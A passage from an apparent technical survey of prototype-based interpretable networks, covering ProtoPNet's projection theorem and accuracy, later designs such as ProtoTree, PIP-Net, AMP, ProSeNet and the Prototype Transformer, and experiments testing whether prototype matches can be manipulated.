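Such an explanation is more complete the closer the other prototypes' weights are to zero. If each of the other 1,990 prototypes kept a weight of −0.001 and had a similarity of 0.5, together they would subtract about one point. That would not matter in the woodpecker example, but it could change the prediction when two species have nearly equal totals. Carmichael and colleagues count the numbers that go into one prediction. The predicted species has ten prototypes, each with a similarity and a weight, which makes 20 numbers. Checking the negative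 evidence as well brings the total to 4,000.

In practice the stages alternate, and Moffett (2026) sets out the usual schedule in *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*. A short warm-up trains only the prototypes and the added layers. Next, the whole network except the last layer is trained together, followed by projection. The cycle of refitting the last layer, joint training and projection then repeats until the results stop improving, and the process ends with a final refit of the last layer. Designers must choose many settings, including the weights of the two loss terms, the number of prototypes and the length of each phase. In the accompanying paper, Moffett, Willard, Rudin and colleagues describe the original network as highly sensitive to such settings and hard to train.

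### What the projection theorem guarantees

Projection moves the prototypes after the network has learned to classify with them, so it can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the effect on an image the network already classifies correctly. Its assumptions are, in plain words:

- For each prototype, the closest latent patch in the image is the same before and after projection.
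- Projection moves each prototype only a small fraction of its distance from that patch.
- The prototypes of the correct class are already fairly close to the image, at a distance of less than 1.
- Every class has the same number of prototypes.
- Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for all others.

A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 determines how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes per class, the logit of the correct class can then fall by at most

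$$\Delta_{\max} = 10\,\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and the logit of any other class can rise by at most the same amount. The prediction is safe if the top two logits are at least $2\Delta_{\max}$ apart.

The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ is 2.25 when $\delta$ is 0.5 and approaches 2 at either end of the range. The bound is therefore never below 10 log 2, about 6.9, and the guarantee applies only when the top two logits differ by about 14 or more. Only very confident predictions, like the one for the handwritten 6, have such a large gap.

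Even this figure is optimistic. When $\delta$ is close to 0 or 1, the theorem allows the prototypes of the wrong classes almost no movement. They can move furthest, about a fifth of their distance from the image's closest patch, when $\delta$ is near 0.44, but the required gap is then 16.2. The woodpecker's gap of 15.85 would fall just short, so the theorem would cover it only if the prototypes had moved less.

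The condition on the correct class is strictest for the prototypes that match the image best. With the same $\delta$, a prototype at a distance of 0.5 from the image's closest patch may move by 0.1, but one at a distance of 0.1 may move by only 0.02. Failing the condition does not mean that a prediction is in danger. For example, projection moves a prototype all the way to a patch of a training photograph, so that photograph always fails the condition unless the prototype did not need to move. But the move increases the photograph's similarity to the prototype, which can only help the correct class.

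The training procedure does not quite satisfy the assumption about the weights either. At the first projection, a prototype's weight for every other species is −0.5 rather than 0. After refitting, those weights are near zero, but a prototype's weight for its own species is no longer exactly 1.

The theorem gives a reason to expect little harm when projection moves the prototypes only slightly and the network was very confident. It does not guarantee the same accuracy over a whole test set, because difficult photographs have small gaps. The bound also describes a worst case, in which all ten prototypes of a class shift in the unfavourable direction, so the typical change is probably much smaller. Designers therefore have to measure accuracy after projection. Carmichael and colleagues list several later networks that leave projection out, mainly because it lowered accuracy. Those networks lose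 the exact link between a prototype and a photograph.

### Drawing a prototype as part of a photograph

A prototype is a list of numbers, but the user needs a picture. Projection identifies the photograph the prototype came from, and the designers then choose which of its pixels to show. They pass the photograph through the trained network and calculate the prototype's similarity to each of the photograph's 49 latent patches, which gives a 7 by 7 map. They use smooth interpolation to enlarge the map to the photograph's size, 224 by 224 pixels. The prototype's picture is the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5 per cent of the values in the enlarged map.

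Five per cent of the pixels is about 2,500. If they form one compact area, the rectangle measures roughly 50 by 50 pixels, somewhat larger than a 32-by-32-pixel grid cell. If the high values fall in two separate places, the rectangle must enclose both and may cover much of the bird. The same procedure draws a box on the new photograph around the region that matches the prototype. An explanation shows the new photograph with its box, the prototype's crop, the training photograph it came from, and the similarity score.

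None of these steps affects the prediction. The crop depends on the assumption that each position in the grid describes the corresponding region of the photograph. Later studies dispute this assumption because the latent patch at a position can depend on pixels from much of the image.

Chen and colleagues checked by eye whether their prototypes represented recognisable parts. For a given prototype, they found the closest image patches in the training and test sets. For one prototype these were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, for another the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers, and for a third the feet of a gull. They report that the nearest patches generally show the same kind of part and mostly come from the prototype's own species. The paper gives a few examples but no count, so it is hard to know how many of the 2,000 prototypes are as clear as the albatross heads.

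One of the reviewers of Chen and colleagues' paper asked why nobody could extract prototypical cases from existing attention models, which are networks that mark the image regions they rely on. This amounts to asking why the cases have to be built in. Chen and colleagues replied in the published paper that one could find the images that most strongly activate a filter in a trained attention model and call those prototypes. But the model would not use these prototypes in its calculation, so explanations based on them would not always be faithful to its decisions. ProtoPNet uses its similarity scores to classify images, so it could not classify anything without its prototypes.

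### Accuracy in 2019

Chen and colleagues trained each of the six networks without the prototype layer on the same altered copies of the photographs. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs on photographs cropped to the bird.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
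| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

Adding prototypes raised the accuracy of both VGG networks, lowered that of both ResNets by more than three points, and lowered that of the DenseNets by less. The designers call the accuracies comparable. The largest loss, 3.5 points, means that about 200 more of the 5,794 test photographs were misclassified. The two versions of DenseNet-121 are practically equal. For the other networks, the differences are larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points.

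Averaged over the six backbones, ProtoPNet was 0.8 points less accurate than the ordinary networks. A designer who wants the most accurate classifier, however, would compare the best network of each kind. The best ordinary network reached 82.3 per cent and the best ProtoPNet 80.2 per cent, so building in the cases lowered accuracy by about two points in that comparison. This test is also more informative than the one on handwritten digits.

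The advantage for VGG networks may not hold generally. *This Looks Better than That* (2024), a paper on an improved ProtoPNet, compared the original design with ordinary networks on uncropped photographs and reports that the original scored more than four points lower with both VGG backbones.

Cropping made the task easier. People had drawn a rectangle around each bird in the dataset, and the designers used these rectangles to crop the photographs for both training and testing. A photograph taken in a garden has no such rectangle. On full photographs, ProtoPNets based on VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 reached 72.7, 74.4 and 75.7 per cent accuracy, four to six points lower than on cropped ones.

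The designers also used the test set to choose the networks they reported. Researchers normally make such choices with a separate validation set and use the test set only once, at the end. Carmichael and colleagues inspected the published code and found no validation set. The program measured accuracy on the test photographs during training, and those measurements influenced when training stopped. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), which adapts ProtoPNet to images of breast masses, likewise notes that the original work selected its best model and evaluated it on the same set. Accuracies obtained this way tend to be somewhat too high, because the network is chosen partly for how well it happens to suit the test photographs.

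Carmichael and colleagues came close to the original accuracies using the published code and instructions but could not reproduce them. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) reports that a VGG-19 version retrained on cropped photographs reached 75.1 per cent instead of 78.0, which would cancel the gain over the ordinary network. One retrained network is weak evidence, because ProtoPNet is so sensitive to its settings. If the designers selected their ordinary networks in the same way, the comparison between the two columns would be less affected than the figures themselves.

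Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models. ProtoPNet's accuracy was within three percentage points of that of the ordinary networks.

### Combining several networks

The designers raised accuracy further by training several ProtoPNets with different backbones and adding up their logits. A combination of VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 reached 84.8 per cent on cropped photographs, 4.6 points more than the best of the three alone. On full photographs, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 together reached 80.8 per cent, a gain of 5.1 points. The combined network for cars reached 91.4 per cent.

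These figures were close to the best of their time. On cropped photographs of birds, Chen and colleagues cite 85.1 per cent for B-CNN, a network without built-in explanations. The gap was wider on full photographs, where an attention model called MA-CNN had reached 86.5 per cent. Both comparisons are between three combined ProtoPNets and a single published model. Combining ordinary networks usually makes them more accurate too, so the results do not show that three ProtoPNets would match three ordinary networks.

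Chen and colleagues describe each ProtoPNet as a scoring sheet for every species, on which similarities to prototypes earn points. They argue that adding the logits of three networks only makes the sheet longer, so the combination remains interpretable in the same way. The explanation does keep its form, and the sum is still exactly what the network computes, but it is three times as long. A species now has 30 prototypes instead of 10, and the network has 6,000 instead of 2,000. To check the positive evidence for one bird, a user has to go through 60 numbers, 30 crops and the 30 regions they match.

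The three networks also have separate latent spaces, so a similarity of 4 in one need not mean as close a resemblance as a similarity of 4 in another. The same wing may also add points three times, through three near-identical prototypes. A reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper questioned the number of prototypes even in a single network, asking how they had arrived at ten per class and remarking that people probably look at fewer than ten regions when they identify a bird.

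## Later designs: ProtoTree, PIP-Net and prototypes in language models

A ProtoPNet for 200 bird species has 2,000 prototypes, far more than a user can check. Some are near duplicates, and some show sky or leaves instead of birds. Later designers tried to fix these problems by changing how the network arranges or learns its prototypes. Several of these changes also made prototypes correspond less directly to real training examples.

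### ProtoTree: one prototype at each fork

In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) arranged the prototypes in a binary tree. Each fork, or node, of their ProtoTree holds one prototype, such as a red chest. At test time, a photograph goes right if it has a patch close to the prototype, and left otherwise. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds a probability for every species.

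During training, a photograph takes both branches at once. As in ProtoPNet, the network finds the latent patch $z^*$ closest to the prototype $p$. The share of the photograph that goes right is

$$p_{\text{right}} = \exp(-\lVert z^* - p\rVert)$$

and the rest goes left. Suppose the first prototype is a red chest, at a distance of 0.1 from the closest patch, and the next one on the right is a black wing, at a distance of 0.2. The shares going right are 0.905 and 0.819, so 0.741 of the photograph reaches the leaf for birds with both features. Another 0.164 reaches the leaf for a red chest without a black wing, and 0.095 turns left at the first fork. The prediction is the average of the leaves' probabilities, weighted by these shares. This soft routing makes training possible, because a small change in a prototype changes the prediction a little. With all-or-nothing forks, most small changes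 would have no effect.

Training ProtoTree adjusts the backbone and the prototypes to lower the classification error, and a separate rule updates the probabilities in the leaves. ProtoTree doesn't assign prototypes to species and needs no cluster or separation loss.

A ProtoTree with nine levels of forks starts with 511 prototypes and 512 leaves. After training, most leaves either favour one species or give all species nearly the same probability. Nauta and colleagues remove the second kind, along with any forks that lead only to them, which leaves about 202 prototypes. Projecting each remaining prototype onto its nearest training patch then moves it by only 0.002 on average, and accuracy stays at 82.2 per cent. ProtoTree therefore needs projection only once, after training, whereas ProtoPNet repeats it.

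At test time, the network can follow a single path. Taking the path to the leaf with the largest share gives the same prediction as the average over all leaves for 99.9 per cent of the test photographs. Turning right whenever the share going right is above one half gives the same prediction for 98.7 per cent. A path passes 8.3 prototypes on average and at most nine, so a user can check every step.

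Some of those steps depend on what a photograph lacks. The tree identifies a scarlet tanager by its red chest, its black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. Chen and colleagues tried to remove such reasoning by exclusion from ProtoPNet, but Nauta and colleagues consider it an advantage because it reduces the number of prototypes and is closer to how people reason.

Some prototypes still match the background instead of the bird. One ProtoTree separates the gray catbird from the black tern by a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them. The designers point out that the tree at least exposes this bias. They also found that prototypes near the root are sometimes unclear, probably because one patch has to divide many species into two groups.

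ProtoTree's average accuracy on the bird dataset CUB-200-2011 was 82.2 per cent over five runs, against 79.2 per cent for ProtoPNet with ResNet-34. But ProtoTree used the larger ResNet-50, pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. On cars, where both designs used networks pretrained on ImageNet, the gap was only half a point (86.6 against 86.1 per cent). Much of the gain on birds may therefore come from the backbone. Averaging the predictions of five trees raised the accuracy on birds to 87.2 per cent. The five trees had 1,008 prototypes in total, with at most 45 to check for one photograph.

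### PIP-Net: learning parts before species

Using few prototypes can make each one harder to interpret. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with clip-art scenes in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. A network trained only to separate happy scenes from sad ones could place the sun and the dog close together in the latent space and use one prototype for both. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree carry this risk because they train prototypes to separate classes, whether or not the matching patches look alike to a person.

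Nauta and colleagues measured the problem by calculating each prototype's purity, which is how often the matching patches in its ten most similar photographs contain the same annotated part of the bird. On test photographs, average purity was 0.46 for ProtoPNet and 0.14 for ProtoTree, both with a ResNet backbone. ProtoTree's explanations are short, but the ten best matches for one of its prototypes rarely show the same part. The measure is a little harsh, because a prototype that matches anything bright blue would score badly even though a person could understand it.

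PIP-Net represents each possible prototype by one number at each position in its backbone's output, without using prototype vectors or distances. The output is a grid of 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 positions, with 768 numbers per position for the ConvNeXt backbone and 2,048 for ResNet-50. A softmax turns the numbers at each position into probabilities that the patch there belongs to each prototype. A prototype's highest probability anywhere in the grid is its presence score for the photograph.

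In the first stage of training, the network learns these prototypes without species labels. It receives two altered versions of the same photograph, chosen so that a person would still see them as alike, and an alignment loss encourages it to assign matching patches to the same prototype:

$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\big(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\big)$$

$H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid, and $z'$ and $z''$ are the probabilities for the two versions. With two prototypes, a patch that gets (0.9, 0.1) in both versions has a loss of −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the second version gets (0.1, 0.9), the loss rises to 1.71. If both get (0.5, 0.5), the loss is still 0.69 even though they match exactly, so training favours assigning each patch clearly to one prototype.

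The network could bring this loss to zero by assigning every patch of every photograph to one prototype. A second term prevents this by penalising any prototype that is missing from a whole batch of photographs. It is designed to treat prototypes that occur a few times almost the same as those that occur often, because sky is naturally more common than a red chest.

The second stage adds the species labels and trains the whole network. The weights between prototypes and species cannot be negative, and the formula used for class scores during training pushes unneeded weights to zero. In the ConvNeXt version for birds, 99.3 per cent of the weights are zero. A species' score is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by its weight.

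Because the network has no negative weights and uses no softmax at test time, a photograph without any known part scores near zero for every species, and the network can abstain. A softmax would still divide a total probability of 1 among the species. Nauta and colleagues tested this with thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of bird photographs. The network trained on birds wrongly accepted 1.1 per cent of car photographs and 8.1 per cent of cat and dog photographs.

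PIP-Net reached 84.3 per cent accuracy on CUB-200-2011 with ConvNeXt and 495 prototypes, and 82.0 per cent with ResNet-50 and 731 prototypes. With ConvNeXt, a photograph contains about ten prototypes with non-zero weights, four of which support the predicted species. Purity on test photographs was 0.93 with ConvNeXt and 0.65 with ResNet-50. The training method improves on ProtoPNet even with a ResNet, but much of the highest score comes from the backbone.

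Despite the high purity of PIP-Net's prototypes, users often encounter ones whose meaning is unclear, according to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds a new design on PIP-Net. PIP-Net also records only whether a part is present, so it cannot distinguish two classes by how many times a part occurs.

### Prototype collapse

PIP-Net's second loss term guards against one form of prototype collapse, the tendency of several prototypes to settle on the same region. Zhu, Fan and colleagues, in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, observe that the prototypes in part-prototype networks usually focus on redundant concepts. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, show a ProtoPNet in which six of a species' ten prototypes mark nearly the same wing pattern. The explanation then presents one piece of evidence six times, and the class score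 counts it six times.

ProtoPNet's cluster cost permits such duplicates, but Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* that neural collapse is a deeper cause. Late in training, a network can keep reducing its classification error by making the features of each class more alike. If every patch from a species' photographs moved to the same point, all of that species' prototypes would move there too. Useful networks do not reach this limit, since a ProtoPNet there could not distinguish a head from a wing, but training can push features toward it long before that.

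Prototypes also collapse in networks that learn without class labels, so neural collapse of labelled classes cannot be the whole explanation. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) examined DINOv2, a self-supervised image model with separate prototypes for whole images and for patches. The collapse rate was 98 per cent for the whole-image prototypes and 15.9 per cent for the patch prototypes. The paper attributes collapse to training the encoder and the prototypes together under the same loss, which allows shortcuts, and proposes updating the prototypes with a separate objective.

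A common remedy is to add a penalty for prototypes that are too similar. Jia and colleagues object that such a penalty does not guarantee distinct prototypes, since the classification error can outweigh it.

### Perpendicular prototypes

Jia and colleagues' own network, AMP, uses a constraint instead of a penalty. Each species starts with ten prototypes, which must have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. For a matrix $U$ whose columns are the prototypes, this means $U^\top U = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrices that satisfy this condition form the Stiefel manifold. In two dimensions, the condition allows the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) but rules out (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose dot product is 0.8 instead of 0. Each training step ends by restoring the condition, so two prototypes of a species can never coincide.

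The score for class $c$ is

$$s_c = \sum_k \sigma_{ck}\,\max_z\,(u_{ck}\cdot z)^2$$

where $u_{ck}$ is a prototype, $z$ a latent patch and $\sigma_{ck}$ a weight of at least zero. Training can reduce a weight to exactly zero, which removes the prototype. Most bird photographs end up activating three prototypes.

Perpendicular prototypes can still match the same part of an image. A patch with the vector (3, 4) scores 9 for the prototype (1, 0) and 16 for (0, 1). If the vectors of all the other patches are short, both prototypes match this patch best. Jia and colleagues therefore add two loss terms, one to concentrate each prototype's response in a small area and one to penalise overlap between the areas. In their experiments, the hard constraint had a larger effect than either loss term. Accuracy on CUB-200-2011 fell from 88.4 to 85.2 per cent when the constraint was removed, to 87.0 when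 the first loss term was removed, and to 88.1 when the second was removed.

The squared product is a less natural measure of resemblance than distance. Reversing a patch's vector leaves the score unchanged, and doubling the vector's length quadruples the score. AMP illustrates each prototype with the highest-scoring training patch but does not replace the prototype with that patch. Doing so would break the constraint, since the vectors of real patches are almost never exactly perpendicular.

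### One attention head per prototype

Lin and Wright's network, DAPL, keeps ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes and its similarity formula but compares the prototypes with the outputs of ten attention heads. Each head uses its own weights to recalculate the vector at each grid position as a weighted average of the vectors at all positions, and produces vectors of 16 numbers. DAPL compares a species' first prototype only with the first head's output, its second only with the second head's, and so on.

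The designers expect the heads to specialise in different patterns, but two heads could still learn the same one, so DAPL adds a loss term to keep the heads' prototypes distinct. Because of the averaging, the vector at one position can also contain information from the whole photograph, which makes the position of the best match a less reliable guide to what matched.

To discourage prototypes that respond to the background, Lin and Wright use masks that mark the bird's pixels and add a loss term that penalises a prototype when too much of its response falls outside the mask. Allowing almost no response outside the mask made the results worse. The best accuracy in this test, 82.02 per cent, came from allowing about 20 to 25 per cent of the response to fall outside it.

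They propose two scores, both based on annotations of 15 bird parts. A prototype captures a part if its active region covers more than a fifth of it. Coverage combines the fraction $P$ of prototypes that capture at least one part with the fraction $R$ of parts that at least one prototype captures:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If eight of ten prototypes capture a part but together they capture six of the 15 parts, Coverage is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2, or 0.53. Diversity is 1 minus the average of two quantities, the overlap between prototypes on the same part and the unevenness of the prototypes' distribution over the parts.

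| Network | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.13% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| PixPNet | 76.68% | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL without masks | 81.57% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with masks | 81.69% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

All four networks use DenseNet-161. PixPNet, the version of ProtoPNet by Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, has the highest Diversity but by far the lowest Coverage, so the two scores need to be read together. DAPL has the best combination of the two, but more than half of its gain in Diversity over ProtoPNet came from the masks, which ProtoPNet does not need in training.

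### Accuracy against ordinary networks in 2026

Lin and Wright compare DAPL only with other prototype networks. Jia and colleagues also include ordinary networks in their comparison, and the table shows their results for CUB-200-2011. The plain network is the backbone with an ordinary last layer. PMG is a specialised classifier for telling closely related classes apart and has no built-in explanations.

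| Backbone | Plain network | ProtoPNet | AMP | PMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 80.0% | 80.5% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.1% | 84.0% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 88.5% |

AMP is 3.3 to 7.7 points more accurate than the plain networks and less than one point behind PMG. On cars, it is about 1.5 points behind PMG. Building in prototypes therefore no longer has to make a network less accurate than a plain one, at least for birds and cars.

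PMG is the more demanding comparison, because AMP also has components designed for these tasks. PMG dates from 2020, the same year Nauta and colleagues cited a bird classifier that reached 90.4 per cent on high-resolution images. The table's figures come from photographs cropped to the bird and enlarged to 448 by 448 pixels, and the ResNet-50 had been trained on iNaturalist, so the figures are not directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' 2019 results.

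More varied objects may be harder for PIP-Net to classify. On PartImageNet, which has 158 classes from ImageNet, it reached 85 per cent accuracy with 262 prototypes, while an ordinary ConvNeXt reached 91. The designers had not tuned PIP-Net's settings for that dataset, so tuning might close some of the six-point gap.

### ProSeNet: prototypes from real sequences

For text, which has no grid of image regions, a network can compare whole sequences. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, built such a network, ProSeNet, for restaurant reviews, vehicle fault logs, proteins and heartbeats. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and turns it into one vector. Its similarity to a prototype at distance $d$ is $\exp(-d^2)$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the class scores are sums of these similarities with non-negative weights.

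Every four passes through the training data, the procedure replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training sequence. Ming and colleagues chose this over a decoder, which might produce meaningless sequences. They then shortened the prototypes by removing words one at a time and keeping the versions whose vectors stayed closest to the prototype. This cut the average review from 20.1 to 15.1 words without a significant change in accuracy.

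In one example, the network classifies the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" as negative. The closest prototype, "good food but worst service", has a similarity of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1 for the negative class, so it adds 0.69 × 2.1 = 1.45 to the score. The next, "service is really slow", adds 0.30 × 1.1 = 0.33. A reader can follow this more easily than an explanation of how a network classified a bird image, because the prototypes are in words.

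ProSeNet also produced duplicates when it had more than about two or three times as many prototypes as classes. Ming and colleagues added a penalty of $(d_{\min} - d)^2$ for any two prototypes whose distance $d$ was less than $d_{\min}$, which they set to 1 or 2. With a minimum of 1, two prototypes 0.2 apart incur a penalty of 0.64, and two that are 0.9 apart incur only 0.01. For proteins, accuracy was consistently higher with the penalty.

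ProSeNet classified reviews of fewer than 25 words as positive or negative with 95.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.6 per cent for the same type of recurrent network without prototypes. The figures were 97.0 and 97.4 per cent for proteins, and 97.7 and 98.0 per cent for heartbeats. The accuracy losses are small, though these tasks are fairly easy.

Users can also add, rewrite or delete prototypes, and the network then trains further with the edited set held fixed. This is a practical advantage of building cases into the network, because editing a post-hoc explanation would not change the network's predictions.

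### The Prototype Transformer

ProSeNet classifies finished sequences, whereas a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Most language models are transformers, in which each token gathers information from earlier ones through self-attention. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces self-attention in every layer with 32 prototypes.

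Each prototype $P_k$ controls a channel that carries information forward through the text. A write gate compares every earlier token with the 32 prototypes and divides its information among their channels, giving the largest shares to the prototypes that match best. Each channel keeps a running average of what it has received:

$$m_k = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{jk}\, V x_j}{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{jk}}$$

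Here $x_j$ is the vector of an earlier token, $w_{jk}$ is the share of it that goes to channel $k$, and $V$ is a learned matrix. The number $\beta_k$, between 0 and 1, makes older tokens count less. If $\beta_k$ is 0.5, a token's influence halves at every step, and if it is 0.99, halving takes about 69 steps. A read gate then compares the current token $x_i$ with the same prototypes and sets how much to take from each channel.

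All the information has to pass through 32 channels, so a channel that mixes unrelated topics gives a blurred average of them. Yordanov and colleagues argue that this pushes each prototype to specialise. In the text that activated each prototype most, they found recognisable themes such as women, dates, illnesses and school. Prototypes with short memories tended to respond to punctuation and common short words.

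The Prototype Transformer had a perplexity of 29.5, against 25.8 for an ordinary LLaMA-type transformer trained on the same 250 million tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 26 corresponds to choosing among 26 equally likely tokens. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the Prototype Transformer averaged 67.6 against 71.6. However, a language model acting as judge preferred the Prototype Transformer's text. Both models are tiny by current standards, so it is still unknown how the gap would change at a useful size.

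The design also seems to make poor use of longer contexts. In smaller versions, extending the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised the Prototype Transformer's perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0, while the ordinary transformer's fell slightly, to 61.9. The channels probably become too narrow for that much text. However, the computation they require grows only in proportion to the text's length, while self-attention's grows with the square of the length. The Prototype Transformer generated text faster than the ordinary transformer from about 32,000 tokens.

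Yordanov and colleagues also compared their prototypes with a post-hoc method, a sparse autoencoder. They trained this second network to split the ordinary transformer's internal activity into separate features. GPT-5.1 rated, from 1 to 10, how clearly the main theme of each prototype or feature stood apart from other themes. The prototypes averaged 6.5, and the better set of post-hoc features averaged 5.9. The ratings varied by almost two points within each group, and an average prototype still had nearly four unrelated themes. Building in the prototypes gave a modest advantage in this comparison but made the language model weaker.

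### What happens when a prototype is switched off

A theme found by reading a prototype's examples may have little to do with what the prototype does, so Yordanov and colleagues blocked individual prototypes and measured the effect on the next word. They chose one that responded to words such as "women" and "girls", one that responded to "man" and "boy", and a control without a clear gender.

The clearest result came from a sentence about a government strategy to address inequalities in sport. Blocking the write gate of the "female" prototype lowered the probability of "women" by 16.6 per cent, from 3.2 to about 2.7 per cent. Blocking the "male" one raised it by 17 per cent, and blocking the control raised it by 2.3 per cent. Perplexity over the sentence changed by less than 1 per cent each time, which the designers take as a sign that one can edit the model precisely.

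The other sentences give weaker support. Blocking the "female" prototype lowered the probability of "women" by only 3.1 per cent on average across the five sentences in which it was a plausible next word, and raised it in two of them. Blocking a prototype for New Zealand had a more consistent effect, with an average drop of about 10 per cent over four sentences. For "COVID", the team found a matching prototype in each of three separately trained models. In one of these models, the change in the word's probability after blocking ranged from −22 to +27 per cent across sentences.

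The experiment shows that some prototypes influence the words their names suggest. But the names are only rough labels. Blocking the "female" prototype sometimes made "women" more likely, which nobody could have predicted from the name. The small changes in perplexity are also less impressive where the intervention barely affected the target word.

### Prototypes without a stored example

The Prototype Transformer's prototypes are free vectors that don't correspond to any training text. They are built into the model's calculation, but the model has no past cases to retrieve or solutions to reuse, so this is not case-based reasoning in the ordinary sense.

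The image networks are harder to classify. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) points out that one can trace each ProtoPNet prototype to a training patch. Replacing that patch would change the network's similarity scores. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) notes that PIP-Net has no separate prototype layer. PIP-Net's explanations show training patches that score highly for a prototype, but choosing different patches would not change any prediction. The same is true of the patches that AMP looks up.

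PIP-Net and AMP thus come close to a suggestion that Chen and colleagues rejected in 2019, which was to find the images that most strongly activate part of a trained network and call them prototypes, though in PIP-Net and AMP those parts are trained to be distinct and recognisable. ProtoTree does compute with real patches, but its leaves learn their probabilities separately, so it retrieves part of a case without the solution, which is the species shown in the photograph.

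More of these designs would count as case-based under a broader definition. Aamodt and Plaza allow a set of similar cases to form a generalised case, and a vector learned from hundreds of red chests might qualify. Jia and colleagues likewise describe prototype networks in general as giving case-based explanations. But a user can inspect a real case to check, for example, whether the bird was mislabelled or the photograph was unusual. The user has to guess what a free vector means from the examples that activate it, as with a feature that a post-hoc method finds in an ordinary network.

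## Tests of what a prototype match shows

A user who accepts a part-prototype network's explanation makes three assumptions: that the network scored the paired crops as similar for the same reason they look similar to the user, that the crops contain the pixels that produced the score, and that the few pairs shown are enough to determine the prediction. The network's calculation guarantees none of these. Researchers have tested all three, mostly with ProtoPNet and photographs of birds.

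### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

Comparing crops helps a user only if the network's measure of similarity matches what the user sees as similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look alike to people, and whether patches that look alike to people also get similar scores.

They trained ProtoPNets on CUB-200-2011 with three backbones, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19, using Chen and colleagues' settings. They then took a test photograph that the network classified correctly and chose one of its best-matching prototypes, such as a bird's head that the network had found on the head. The aim was to change the photograph almost invisibly so that this prototype would match somewhere absurd. If $S$ is the set of grid positions where the prototype matched at first, $T$ the set of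 target positions, and $g$ the similarity at a position, they maximised

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} g(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} g(s)$$

They used projected gradient descent, which works out how a small change to each pixel would affect this difference, changes the pixels accordingly, and trims any change that exceeds a limit. They repeated this for 40 steps, with a limit of 8 on a colour scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 per cent. The noise covered only the parts of the photograph that mattered for the two similarities.

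In one example, Hoffmann and colleagues altered a photograph of a bird in a way that a person can't see. The network's head prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had to the head in the original photograph. The network still named the right species in the photographs altered this way, so a test of accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

To measure how often the method works, the researchers took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move the five best-matching prototypes in each. At least one prototype moved in 99.5 per cent of the photographs with ResNet-18 and in 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34. This count is generous because one success in five attempts was enough and the new position could be anywhere else in the photograph.

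Adversarial training, which adds similar noise to the training photographs, reduced these rates to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent. But it lowered accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent with ResNet-18, and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent with ResNet-34. Few designers would accept that loss for explanations that someone can still manipulate in about a third of cases.

The experiment shows that a similarity score can be open to manipulation even when the network uses it to make the prediction. The noise was carefully chosen and would not occur by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues do not find the result very surprising, since neural networks are known to be vulnerable to such noise. Post-hoc explanations have the same weakness, and researchers have studied attacks on them more extensively, so the experiment is not an argument for explaining a network afterwards.

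### Photographs with compression artefacts

The other experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues is closer to something that could happen in practice, such as a designer collecting photographs of some species from a website that compresses its images heavily. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved all the photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20 per cent quality, which leaves artefacts that people barely notice. They then trained a ProtoPNet with each of the three backbones.

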